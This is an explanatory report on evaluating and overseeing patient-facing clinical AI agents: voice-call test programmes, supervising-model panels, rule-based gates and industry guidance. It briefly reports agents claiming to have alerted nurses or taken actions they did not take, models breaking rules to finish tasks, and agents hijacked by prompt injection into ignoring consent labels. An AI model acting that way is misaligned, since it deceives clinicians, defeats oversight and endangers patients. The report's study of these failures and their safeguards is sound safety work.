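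Company audits of live calls suggest that the checkers greatly reduce some types of error. When they were added to the talking model, the error rate fell from 3.1% to 0.01% for medication, from 1.5% to 0.01% for laboratory results and vital signs, and from 7.4% to 0.07% for decisions about involving a human. The error rate for recognising spoken medical terms stayed at 7.3%. If the checkers read the same transcript as the talking model, a misheard drug name can mislead them all.

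### Clinicians playing patients

Hippocratic AI hired 6,234 American clinicians to test its agents. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, the preprint that Bhimani's article summarises, describes them as 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians with an average of 11.5 years' experience. They took part in about 307,000 test calls with four successive versions of the system.

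The review had three tiers. The clinician on the call flagged anything that seemed wrong, the company's nurses then decided whether the concern was valid and how serious it was, and physicians decided the difficult cases. Reviewers graded advice as correct, wrong but harmless, or wrong and capable of causing minor harm, severe harm or death. About 80% of the advice was correct before the first version of Polaris. The company's papers do not fully agree on the later results.

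| Version | Correct advice | Risk of minor harm | Risk of severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 1.0, as reported in 2025 | 96.79% | 1.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 1.0, as reported in 2026 | 93.23% | 1.83% | 0.32% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

Both papers show that the advice became more accurate, but their figures for severe harm conflict. The risk rose between the first and second versions in the 2025 figures but fell by more than two-thirds in the 2026 figures. The 2026 paper also reports a 0.06% risk of death for Polaris 1.0. In another passage, it gives the number of clinicians as 6,527 and the final version's score as 99.58%. A hospital that wants to use these results to assess rare harms should ask the company to reconcile them.

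The company's comparison of Polaris 1.0 with human clinicians shows that the share of correct advice is a poor guide to severe harm. The clinicians gave correct advice 81.16% of the time, and none of their mistakes risked severe harm. Polaris 1.0 gave correct advice far more often, but some of its mistakes did risk severe harm.

The review also depended on the testers noticing errors, because the second and third tiers covered only flagged calls. For Polaris 3.0, reviewers confirmed errors at a rate of 0.62%. If the testers noticed only a third of the errors, as the doctors in the inbox simulation did, the true rate would be about 1.9%. The testers may well have noticed more, since finding errors was their job. The company could measure what share of errors testers notice by planting known errors in some calls.

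### One harm in 10,000 calls

If an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 calls, testers need about 30,000 test calls for a 95% chance that at least one such mistake occurs, by the rule of three. If they notice only half of these mistakes, they need about 60,000 calls for the same chance of finding one.

The programme's 307,000 calls covered four versions, so only some of them tested the final one. The 95% confidence interval around the final version's 99.58% score runs from 99.53% to 99.63%, which implies that it handled roughly 64,000 calls. If none of those calls contained a severe error, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the severe error rate of about one in 21,000 calls. At that rate, ten million patient calls would include about 470 severe errors.

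These calculations are valid only if test calls resemble real ones. A nurse playing a patient knows which symptoms matter and is likely to describe them clearly. A real patient with heart failure may say only that his shoes no longer fit, an example the developers used in 2024 for swelling caused by fluid. He may also be breathless, confused or hard of hearing, or have a television on in the background. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study in which a commercial speech recogniser got 86% of words wrong when patients spoke fewer than five words, compared with 37% when they spoke more than eleven. Testers also don't have to act on the advice after the call, so the test cannot show whether a patient would have understood and followed it.

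Some failures don't fit the harm grades, because a reviewer could grade every sentence in a call as correct and still miss them. In NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Hippocratic AI's Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, for example, the company's chief executive describes a hospice project in which the technology did not give families the emotional support they needed.

Clinical red-teaming, in which testers set up situations likely to produce dangerous errors, needs far fewer calls. If one call in 1,000 involves an emergency and the agent mishandles 10% of emergencies, the dangerous error again occurs once in 10,000 calls. A tester who presents only emergencies has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within 29 calls. However, testers must think of the right emergencies and describe them as patients would.

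Tests of other systems show that a small number of hard cases can reveal a lot. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, gave the consumer chatbot ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in 16 variations each, for 960 interactions. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the chatbot directed 52% of true emergencies to less urgent outpatient care. It failed mostly on less obvious emergencies, and sometimes its own explanation mentioned the danger signs. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* notes that the result applies to the version tested.

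In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, two psychotherapists acted out 12 situations involving suicide risk or substance use with an AI therapist running on GPT-4o. Independent therapists found problematic responses in 29% of the conversations and rated 12.5% as highly critical. If each tester played each situation once, that is seven and three of 24 conversations. Neither study can be used to estimate how often patients would come to harm, because the testers deliberately chose difficult cases. A developer needs both mass testing, which is better for measuring routine accuracy, and red-teaming, which is better for finding dangerous weaknesses.

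### The company's evidence from real calls

The company's publications are sometimes unclear about which calls were tests and which were with patients. Hippocratic AI's *Clinical Research* page describes the 307,000 calls in the test programme as "real patient calls", although its chief executive called them test calls when he announced the results. Mukherjee and colleagues report a 99.9% safety score for Polaris 4 across all connected calls, while Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* displays the same score for Polaris 6.0 beside the number of test calls. If both scores were calculated the same way, the measure no longer distinguishes between versions.

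In the best-described audit of real calls, human experts checked the forms that the agent had filled in. The company randomly sampled 2.5% of all calls, and the experts rechecked every field. In two periods in late 2025, they corrected at least one field in 0.58% and 0.44% of calls. Random sampling is a sound method because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first.

In June 2025, the agents escalated 3.4% of connected calls, either immediately or for human review within 24 hours. By August the share had fallen to 0.77%. This drop is progress only if the agents still escalate the patients who need help. Mukherjee and colleagues present it as progress because unnecessary transfers can overwhelm staff. They put the escalation error rate at 0.07% and graded all the errors as harmless. If that rate is a share of connected calls and every error was a missed escalation, then for every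 100,000 calls the agents escalated 770 and missed another 70, about 8% of the calls that should have gone to a human. The share would be lower if some of the errors were false alarms.

By late 2026, Hippocratic AI claimed more than 323 million patient interactions, 31,000 appropriate escalations to nurses and "zero" incidents of harm. Zero incidents in that many interactions would be very strong evidence of safety if the company had detected every harm, but its safety reviews draw on transcripts, escalation logs and incident reports. Like Utah's reporting rules, these can miss harm that appears after the call. To find this harm, the company would have to follow up a sample of patients or check their hospital records.

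Real calls also show how many patients an agent fails to reach. At WellSpan Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in Pennsylvania and Maryland, the agent called 11,000 women to tell them their mammogram results were normal. It connected with 45.6% of them and completed the conversation with 24.9%. Those who rated the call were very satisfied. However, a service meant to find patients who are getting worse needs another way to reach those the agent misses.

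### Studies of other calling agents

*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, a 2026 focus-group study, notes that little research exists on conversational AI that calls patients. The most informative study of escalation, *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), tested Dora, an older kind of agent that follows a fixed script and sorts each answer into set categories. Dora called 105 Dutch patients one week and four weeks after cataract surgery, in addition to their normal care. Some of the study's authors worked for Ufonia, which makes Dora.

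At one week, the researchers could compare Dora with a clinician's own telephone call for 87 patients. Dora flagged 51 of them for review. The clinicians found a concern in only one of the 87, whom Dora had flagged. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one patient (95% confidence interval 20.7% to 100%). The 50 false alarms are firmer evidence, and they mean a clinic using Dora would still have had to contact more than half of its patients.

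Misheard speech was not the main reason for the false alarms. Clinicians who listened to recordings of Dora's calls, without knowing its verdict, saw possible concerns in 44 of 100. They could not ask further questions to settle a doubt, as a clinician on the phone can.

Dora also missed two of the six patients who reported new floaters, specks in the vision that can signal a damaged retina. It failed to register their first answers, and when it repeated the question, both said no. At four weeks, it raised no concern about four patients whose treatment had to change. Three of them had no symptoms, and their problem was visible only under a microscope at the clinic, so a human caller would have missed it too.

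A larger trial tested an audio chatbot at hospital outpatient reception, with a nurse stepping in when the software detected uncertainty. El Arab and colleagues report that the trial analysed 2,164 patients, who were more satisfied with the chatbot and nurse together than with a nurse alone. The uncertainty check missed six of the 40 replies that reviewers later judged doubtful or potentially harmful, so the nurse would not have been alerted to them.

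Other studies measured engagement more than safety. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, a 2026 randomised trial, tested a programme that included AI calls, and 49.5% of 5,498 call attempts connected. Adverse events affected 2.6% of patients in the programme and 2.2% of the others, but there were too few events to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory Healthcare enlists AI agents for at-home cardiac care* describes calls to 2,000 older adults with high blood pressure. The agent reached 85% of them, and 60% of those gave a valid reading during the call. A researcher from the company Guidehealth presented the study, according to HealthDay's *Voice-Based AI Enables Collection of BP Measurements at Home* (2025).

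*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that deal with patients, found that some claimed to have taken clinical actions without having called the necessary tool. On the phone, this could cause another type of escalation failure, in which an agent says it has alerted the nurse when it has not, and the patient waits for help that isn't coming. A hospital can guard against this by having separate software confirm that the alert exists before the agent mentions it, as Polaris checks its bookings.

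### A consensus framework applied to two calls

*Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI* (Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a set of safeguards. Experts from industry, universities and clinical informatics formed a taskforce on voice AI, discussed five examples of use and agreed on the risks common to those examples. The abstract describes no formal method for reaching consensus, such as rounds of anonymous voting, so it is unclear how much the members disagreed. Members from industry may also have a commercial interest in rules that let hospitals adopt these agents. Co-author Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health Research Institute co-chairs a group that has published a separate standard for AI communication with patients, according to TechTarget.

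The framework sorts risks by whether they arise in the agent, the data, the patient or the clinician's work. It does not rank calls from low to high risk, so a hospital has to decide how strictly to apply each safeguard. The last two columns below show how it might do so for an appointment reminder and for a call to a patient who has recently been in hospital with heart failure.

| Level | Safeguards proposed | Appointment reminder | Heart failure follow-up |
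|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Checks on transcription, answers based on reliable knowledge, compulsory checklists, bias tests, red-teamed escalation triggers | Check the date against the booking system, and escalate if the patient mentions an emergency | Ask every question on the list, and recognise danger signs in everyday language |
| Data | Identity checks, accurate data, shared standards, governance | Confirm who has answered before naming the clinic | Also have the current drug list and recent weights |
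| Patient | Equal access, suitability, a clear route to a human | Offer other languages and a number to call | Have a nurse call patients who can't use the agent or don't answer |
| Clinician | Ranked alerts, clear liability, outputs that fit the workflow, power to override | Send cancellations to the booking staff | Send urgent alerts to a named nurse first |

Even an appointment reminder call needs an escalation trigger, because a patient may say that her chest has been hurting since breakfast and she can't come on Tuesday. A heart failure check-in call carries more risk because it is meant to find patients who are getting worse. The 2024 Polaris paper's script has the agent ask about breathlessness, chest pain, swelling, extra pillows at night, and weight gain of more than two pounds in a day or five in a week. A patient who has started sleeping in an armchair might truthfully answer no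 to the question about pillows, and the agent could then miss a sign of worsening heart failure.

Jayaraman and colleagues also call for a balance between missed cases and false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are getting worse after heart failure. An agent that caught them all but raised false alarms as often as Dora would send about 600 patients to the nurses. A stricter agent that raised false alarms for only 5% of the stable patients would send fewer than 100. But if it caught 85% of the worsening patients, the same share as the uncertainty check in the reception trial, it would miss seven or eight. The hospital has to choose between these errors based on how many nurses it has and how quickly a missed patient could deteriorate.

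Nobody appears to have tested the framework in practice. A hospital could start with heart failure calls and adapt the Dora study's design. It would have both the agent and a nurse call the same patients, without either seeing the other's assessment, and then check which patients returned to hospital within a month.

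## Automated checks on agents: retrieval, supervising models and fixed rules

Developers use three main kinds of software to catch an agent's errors before they take effect. Retrieval gives the agent documents to base its answer on, supervising models review what it proposes, and fixed rules block any action that breaks a condition written in advance. Most research on these checks deals with written advice and orders, although Hippocratic AI's checkers work during phone calls. The evidence comes from benchmarks, simulations and past records, and none of the studies below measured what happened to patients.

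A metformin order can illustrate how the three checks differ. The woman with type 2 diabetes asks to renew her metformin. Her eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, was 70 last year and 24 last week. The American label rules out metformin below 30, but the agent proposes to renew her full dose.

### How often agents get record work wrong

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, 2025) gave agents 300 tasks written by doctors, such as finding a laboratory value or ordering a test, in a simulated record system with data on 100 patients. The best model completed 69.67% of them. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, cites later work in which GPT-4.1 reached 91.0%, and 98.0% with an added memory component.

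A score of 98% is weak evidence of how well an agent prescribes, however, because only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) therefore added 15 potassium and magnesium tasks to study more medication errors. The benchmark also never saves an agent's orders. It checks that an order is in a readable format, tells the agent that the order succeeded, and grades the transcript. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) confirmed this across 1,000 runs. Agents issued 189 requests for services, and the record server stored none of them.

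*PhysicianBench*, by Liu and colleagues, does save the orders, and then searches the record for the right drug, dose and frequency. Its tasks are also much longer than those in *MedAgentBench*, which allows at most eight rounds. The best agent completed 46% of the *PhysicianBench* tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, and no open-source model completed more than 19%. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tested models with doctors who leave part of a request unstated and patients who answer ambiguously, and found even the strongest models far from reliable. Newer models will probably do better on both tests, but on long tasks the checks described below would have had many errors to catch.

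### Looking up the guidance

A retrieval system splits guidelines, drug labels and other documents into short passages. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the agent searches for information on metformin and kidney disease, for example, the system converts the query the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the language model's input. The language model then writes its answer, often with citations.

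An error can get through each of these steps. The closest matching passage may be the wrong one, such as advice on starting metformin in a newly diagnosed patient, or a guideline that has since changed.

The model can also misread the right passage. The metformin label advises against starting the drug at an eGFR between 30 and 45 but lets some patients who already take it continue, and a model could wrongly apply that exception to a patient with an eGFR of 24. Models can make similar mistakes with health records. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a benchmark built on the standard electronic record format, notes that a medication request does not show that anyone gave the drug, and that a result marked "entered in error" is not a negative result.

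Finally, the agent may have the right guidance but the wrong facts about the patient. If it finds last year's eGFR of 70, following the label means going ahead. This error seems to be common. In *ClinLens* (2026), where agents analysed patients' data over time, the best agent gave the right final answer in 54.0% of tasks but met the stricter standard for a valid analysis in only 29.4%. The agents' main problem was keeping to the right patient and episode of care.

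### Harmful advice in 1,100 cases

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since updated with models from 2026, is the best recent comparison of retrieval tools with ordinary models. The study began with 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect patients. Specialists then chose ten variations of each case that should not affect the advice, bringing the total to 1,100 cases.

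For each case, three doctors rated possible actions, 4,249 in all, from clearly harmful to clearly necessary. A system could therefore do harm by recommending a bad action or by leaving out a necessary one. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors had rated it severe.

The researchers tested 20 language models and four widely used clinical tools that retrieve medical sources. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The retrieval tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

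These figures do not measure how often patients would be injured. A language model marked the answers, and it often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might have added.

The study's results favour the retrieval tools, but they can't show how much of the advantage comes from retrieval, because the tools are finished products with their own detailed instructions. When the researchers asked every system for more complete answers, the general models improved and the retrieval tools got worse, so instructions clearly matter. A cleaner test would run one model with and without retrieval on the same cases.

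These omissions matter for the design of any check, because retrieval may not catch them. A search about the metformin dose returns passages about that dose, which may not mention that a sudden fall in kidney function needs a repeat test and an investigation of the cause. Doctors may not add the missing steps either. In a randomised part of the study, 101 doctors wrote better plans for these cases when they had access to AI, but they left out many of its appropriate suggestions.

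### Supervising models in three tiers

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, arranged supervising models like the staff of a hospital, with nurses, doctors and specialists. A case passes through the system, called TAO, as follows:

1. A recruiting model reads the case and chooses the expertise it needs, such as a pharmacist or a cardiologist.
2. A routing model assesses risk and complexity and assigns each expert to a tier. Tier 1 screens for obvious dangers, tier 2 reviews the case within a specialty, and tier 3 settles complex or critical cases. The tiers hold at most three, two and one agents.
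3. Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score, its reasons and a yes or no on escalation. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case.
4. A single yes is enough to propose moving the case up. The next tier can refuse and return it with comments. Tier 2 accepted 85.0% of the cases that tier 1 sent up, and tier 3 accepted 70.1% of those from tier 2.
5. A final model reads all the opinions and issues a risk level and a recommendation.

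In one example, a doctor had prescribed the wrong drugs to a 21-year-old woman on dialysis and asked for a short text message apologising to her. A pharmacist agent in tier 1 rated the case high risk, because failing kidneys make drug errors more dangerous, and passed it to tier 2, which gave the same rating. The final model raised the rating to critical and recommended finding out immediately which drugs were involved and how they had affected her. A simple filter would probably have classified this as a harmless request for help with a message.

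TAO can also request human review. It did so mostly in cases that its agents rated high or critical risk, even when they were more than 90% confident. Risk is a better trigger for review than low confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. But if the agents mistake a dangerous case for a routine one, it may never reach a person.

Kim and colleagues compared TAO with single models given various instructions, with groups of models that voted or debated, and with three earlier systems of medical or defensive agents. These are the results on four benchmarks when every system ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

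| Benchmark | What it tests | Best alternative | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Appropriate replies to risky medical requests | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Medical triage | Choices that match a given ethical priority | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resistance to harmful requests that use images | 89.2% | 90.3% |

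The largest gain, 8.2 percentage points, came in the red-teaming test with an older model. Most gains in the table are about as small as the variation between runs. The tests also do not closely resemble clinical orders. The triage benchmark, for example, measures whether a model follows a stated value such as fairness, not whether it sends the sickest patient first.

The results on the fifth benchmark, MedSafetyBench, are hard to use. The paper defines the score as a measure of harmfulness, on which lower is safer, yet presents TAO's score of 4.85 out of 5, the highest of any system, as the best. The definition may be the wrong way round. But the researchers also used this benchmark to test the effect of removing tiers. Removing tier 1 lowered the score most and removing tier 3 least, so they concluded that the first tier is the most important. Tier 1 had three agents, tier 2 had two and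 tier 3 had one, so the differences may only reflect the number of agents removed.

Six doctors then worked through 20 triage scenarios and judged how TAO had handled them. TAO got eight right alone and 12 with feedback from doctors, and no correct answer became wrong. Four corrected answers are too few to rule out chance. The doctors themselves averaged 51.8%, or about ten right. They agreed moderately on whether a case had needed human oversight, but hardly at all on whether TAO's final answer was appropriate or had dealt with the main risks, which makes it difficult to say how good the supervision was.

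### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistake

TAO's pharmacist and specialist are general-purpose models with different instructions, and in the main comparison all the agents ran on the same model. Telling a model to act as a pharmacist can make it focus on drug doses, but it adds no knowledge. If the model learned an outdated kidney-function limit in training, every agent on the team may apply it. If the agent attributes the patient's fall in eGFR to a stomach infection and dehydration, a supervisor built on the same model is likely to do the same. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may make correlated errors for this reason.

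The NOHARM study offers some evidence that mixing models helps. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise their own advice or each other's. Scores were 2.6 points higher when models reviewed another model's answer than when they reviewed their own. Complete and appropriate advice scored higher, and severe errors carried the most weight. The choice of final reviewer affected scores more than the mix of models did, and some teams did worse than their best member alone. A hospital would therefore gain more from having a strong model check a weaker one than from adding a third or fourth model.

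Developers can also try to improve the model itself by training it on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its answers against these principles, and the developer trains it on the results. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses written principles for checking instead of training. Several models mark a medical answer against principles that cover various harms, including psychological and economic harm. Principles are most useful when the danger is visible in the request or the reply, as when someone asks for a lethal dose. The metformin order looks harmless, so a model that applies the principle of avoiding harm will still approve it if it takes the eGFR to be 70.

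### Rules that give the same answer every time

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, leave the final check to ordinary program code. Their system, developed mainly at Duke University, lets a language model propose an action but gives it no power to carry it out. ClinGuard takes a time-stamped snapshot of the relevant data and puts the proposal through five gates:

1. Does the agent have permission to see this data and do this?
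2. Does every claim point to a source?
3. Does the action satisfy the hospital's and insurer's rules?
4. Is the proposal complete and consistent?
5. How risky is it, who is responsible, and who has to sign?

When a proposal fails one of the five gates, ClinGuard stops the process and either returns the proposal for revision or blocks it and alerts a named person. Proposals that pass all five gates can go ahead, but high-risk clinical orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them.

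In the worked example, a hospital patient needs a place in a nursing facility. American rules require a screening form for some patients before admission. The agent proposes sending the referral without the form, so the proposal fails a rule, which returns the code for a missing document. ClinGuard gives the verdict "revise" and drafts a task for someone to complete the form.

The log records the data available at the time of the decision, the version of each rule, the facilities considered and why each was rejected, the verdict, and any signatures still needed. Each entry also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so if anyone later alters an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. After an incident, investigators can reconstruct what information the system had when it made the decision.

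To test the rules, the researchers planted five kinds of fault in proposals for 200 synthetic patients and 100 patients from anonymised hospital records. They counted a fault as caught only if the right check fired on the faulty version and not on the original.

| Planted fault | Caught, synthetic patients | Caught, hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Required document missing | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| Citation of a policy that does not exist | 99.0% | 100% |
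| Step taken before its conditions were met | 100% | 100% |
| Decision based on an out-of-date snapshot | 100% | 100% |
| Unfinished task reported as complete | 100% | 100% |
| All faults | 91.1% | 87.4% |

The low figures for missing documents are partly an artefact. Neither set of records contained the screening form, so the rule already flagged the original records. The near-perfect figures need as much caution. The researchers derived the faults from the checks themselves, so these figures show that the code works as designed, but not how many of an agent's natural mistakes would match one of the rules.

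A bigger gap is that ClinGuard never approved anything. In a separate test, it either sent back each of the 674 proposed transactions or passed it to a human, partly because the old records lacked forms, insurance details and contacts. So nobody knows how often it would block sound work in a hospital with complete records. Wu, Nagori and colleagues state that they have not shown any benefit to patients or staff, that only the nursing-facility pathway exists so far, and that the connection for writing to commercial health records is only a specification. They plan a randomised trial at Duke, in which hospital units would start using the system at different times. Three of them have applied for a patent on the approach.

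The design still has practical advantages over a panel of models. The same snapshot and rules always produce the same verdict, so a hospital can rerun old cases before changing a rule and see which decisions would change. ClinGuard requires test cases where a rule must fire, cases where it must not, and cases where it must report that it lacks the information to decide. Its checks typically added about a tenth of a second, whereas TAO took an average of 19 seconds per case in one comparison. ClinGuard also raises an alarm if its approval rate reaches 100% without a change in policies, which is sensible because a high agreement rate proves little.

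People have to write each rule, update it when guidance changes and decide what happens in cases it does not cover, and the rules are only as good as that work. Terms such as "unstable" need a measurable definition, for example blood pressure below a set level for more than 15 minutes. Where the facts exist only in free text, ClinGuard uses a model to interpret them, which brings back some of the unpredictability of model judgement. ClinGuard treats any of the model's answers below a set confidence, initially 0.9, as unknown.

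The simplest rule is least privilege, which gives an agent only the data and permissions its task needs. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a general design proposal, gives the example of a diagnostic agent that can read health records but can't change them or issue prescriptions. Such an agent could still give bad advice about metformin, but it couldn't send an order for the drug to a pharmacy.

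### The metformin order under all three checks

ClinGuard's published rules do not include one for metformin, so a hospital would have to write it. The rule might block any metformin order if the latest eGFR is below 30, and send the case to a clinician if there is no result from the past three months. The table shows what each check would probably do with different versions of the error. These predictions are inferred from how the methods work, since nobody has run this comparison.

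| What went wrong | Retrieval | Supervising model | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used last year's eGFR | Misses it, because the label permits the drug at 70 | Catches it only if it searches the record itself | Catches it |
| The agent saw the 24 but blamed dehydration | May catch it if the passage is clear | May catch it, less likely on the same model | Catches it |
| The new result is only in a scanned letter | Misses it unless the agent reads the letter | May catch it if it reads the letter | Escalates, because it finds no recent result |
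| The order is for a combined tablet that contains metformin | Depends on the passage found | Probably catches it | Misses it if the rule lists only plain metformin |
| The agent cancels the drug but arranges no repeat test | May catch it if the guidance mentions one | May catch it | Misses it without a separate rule |

The fixed rule does well in the first two rows mainly because it takes the eGFR directly from the record. A supervising model would catch more if it also read the eGFR from the record, and a rule would catch less if it relied on the agent's summary. When a hospital buys a checker, the source of the checker's data may matter more than whether it is a model or a rule.

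Omissions, in the last row, are the hardest errors for rules to catch. A rule that checks orders can't catch one the agent failed to place, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. Rules can catch some of them if they are triggered by the patient's condition, such as a rule requiring a repeat test within a week whenever eGFR falls by half. ClinGuard similarly alerts a case manager if a nursing facility has not acknowledged a referral within four hours. But the hospital has to think of each omission in advance. A supervising model can detect omissions that nobody anticipated, so it is better to use the model to check for omissions and the rules to enforce known limits on drugs and doses.

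## Voluntary guidance from the Coalition for Health AI and the American Medical Association

In 2026 two American organisations published advice for hospitals on how to connect clinical agents to hospital systems, test the agents and decide who is responsible for their mistakes. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led partnership of companies, hospitals and researchers, released a technical guide and a testing framework in July. In October the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest organisation of physicians, published a framework for agents that take on clinical work. The guidance is voluntary, and it consists of written proposals supported by reasoning and by evidence gathered elsewhere.

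### Who wrote the Coalition's guide

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) assigned its guidance to a work group on agents. CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups* lists eight leaders for the group, one from Duke University and seven from companies, including Innovaccer, PointClickCare and Elsevier, that sell software or information to health care organisations. When CHAI (2026) launched the documents on 29 July, it thanked 22 members, who included doctors, nurses and a pharmacist but no patient organisation.

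Companies that build agents know how agents fail in daily use, which academic studies often miss. They also benefit from guidance that treats agents as a normal hospital purchase and lets the customer decide what counts as a pass. But the group also advises hospitals to avoid agents for some tasks, so it did not simply write in its own favour.

CHAI's *Agentic AI* framework covers systems that use tools over several steps, keep a memory or connect to the health record, but not basic chatbots that cannot act on other systems. The group worked through examples such as supporting clinical decisions, preparing summaries before a visit and booking appointments by phone. One member said "every phone call is an edge case" in voice scheduling.

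### The two protocols and what they lack

A protocol is a shared set of rules for messages between programs. Two such protocols have emerged for AI agents, as Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging Agent Communication Protocols for Healthcare AI Systems*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools. A program that holds data or performs a service publishes a list of its tools, describing each tool and the inputs it needs. The agent reads the list, picks a tool and sends a request, such as a search for a patient's kidney results since January, and the program returns the results. A developer can therefore connect one agent to a laboratory system and a booking system without inventing a new kind of connection for each.

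Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card, send a task and receive the result. *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a US government explainer, describes A2A as complementing MCP by letting agents work together across organisations.

Both protocols support checks on whether a program may connect. But they are general-purpose and can carry a blood result in the same way as a hotel booking. Neither requires the sender to state why it is sharing a patient's data, what the patient agreed to or which clinician is responsible. The Coalition's work group therefore proposed additions to layer on top of the protocols. It described each addition by the problem it solves, because it expects the technical methods to change faster than the principles.

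### One patient and two agents

Suppose the woman with type 2 diabetes has agreed that her clinic may use her data for her own care and for planning its services, but not for research. A voice agent phones her to book a kidney test, and an analytics agent later studies the clinic's calls. With the Coalition's additions, her data might travel like this:

1. The voice agent requests her phone number and medication list through MCP. The record system attaches two labels to the data, one giving the purpose (arranging her care) and the other the scope of her consent.
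2. She mentions that she has stopped taking a blood pressure pill. The agent drafts a change to her medication list and marks the change as its own.
3. A nurse logs in, checks the draft and confirms it under his own name, which is called attestation. Only then does the change enter her record.
4. The voice agent sends a summary of the call to the analytics agent through A2A, with the consent label still attached. The analytics agent counts her among the patients who booked a test.
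5. A drug company wants a list of patients who have stopped taking that pill, for a study. The analytics agent reads the label and has to refuse to include her.

If a patient mentions chest pain on a call, the agent must transfer the call to a person. The Coalition for Health AI wants this kind of escalation to be unconditional and exempt from optimisation. Companies often adjust agents to shorten calls or reduce transfers, and an agent tuned this way could become slower to transfer an emergency. The rule doesn't help if the agent fails to recognise the danger, as it might with a heart failure patient who complains only that his shoes no longer fit.

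The labels also have weaknesses. A label specifies what the receiving agent may do, but an agent can ignore it if the agent is badly built or has been hijacked through prompt injection. Ordinary program code between the two agents would be a stronger control, because it could withhold the data when the purpose does not match the patient's consent. A label may also get lost when an agent rewrites the data. If the clinic recorded the patient's consent wrongly, every agent will follow an incorrect label.

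Attestation prevents an agent from changing the record without a person's approval, and it identifies that person. It does not show that the person checked carefully, and doctors in the inbox simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Marking the agent's changes could help, since the nurse can focus on one altered line instead of rereading the whole list. But marks do not show omissions, so they would not alert the nurse if the patient also described dizzy spells and the agent left them out.

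The principle behind the attestation rule also conflicts with staged autonomy. The rule itself covers entries in the health record, while Utah's agreement with Doctronic covers prescriptions sent to a pharmacy. But if a hospital applied the same standard to prescriptions, the second stage of Utah's agreement would not meet it, because a doctor would review each renewal only after it was sent.

### Measures without pass marks

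CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* contains dozens of measures for developers and hospitals. The table applies four of them to invented results from a scheduling agent that handled 1,000 calls.

| Measure | What it counts | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-compliant completion | Tasks finished correctly with no rule broken | The agent books 900 appointments but skips the identity check in 45 of them, so it scores 85.5% |
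| Escalation rate | Calls transferred to a person | 80 calls, or 8% |
| Autonomy index | Steps completed correctly without help, within the agent's limits | 6,800 of 8,000 steps, or 85% |
| Trace coverage | Calls with a complete log from start to finish | 970 calls, or 97% |

Counting only finished tasks would give this agent a score of 90% and hide the missing identity checks. Such shortcuts are common in some models. One benchmark that the Coalition cites tested 12 language models on tasks where breaking a rule could help them reach the goal. Violation rates ranged from zero to 62.8%, and most models were at 25% or higher.

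The Coalition also asks hospitals to divide escalations by cause. Of the 80 transferred calls, perhaps 30 went to a person because the clinic's policy required it, 35 because the agent recognised danger or uncertainty, and 15 because the agent got stuck on a call it should have handled. Only the last 15 count as failures. This breakdown improves on a single escalation rate, which a company can present as progress whenever it falls. But it covers only calls the agent transferred. To find the patients it should have transferred but didn't, a hospital would have to check a sample of the other 920 calls.

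A high autonomy index can also be misleading, because a hospital that requires more approvals lowers the score by design. The Coalition wants evaluators to report unsafe or incorrect independent steps separately. Trace coverage needs a similar check, because the 30 calls without complete logs may include those in which the software crashed.

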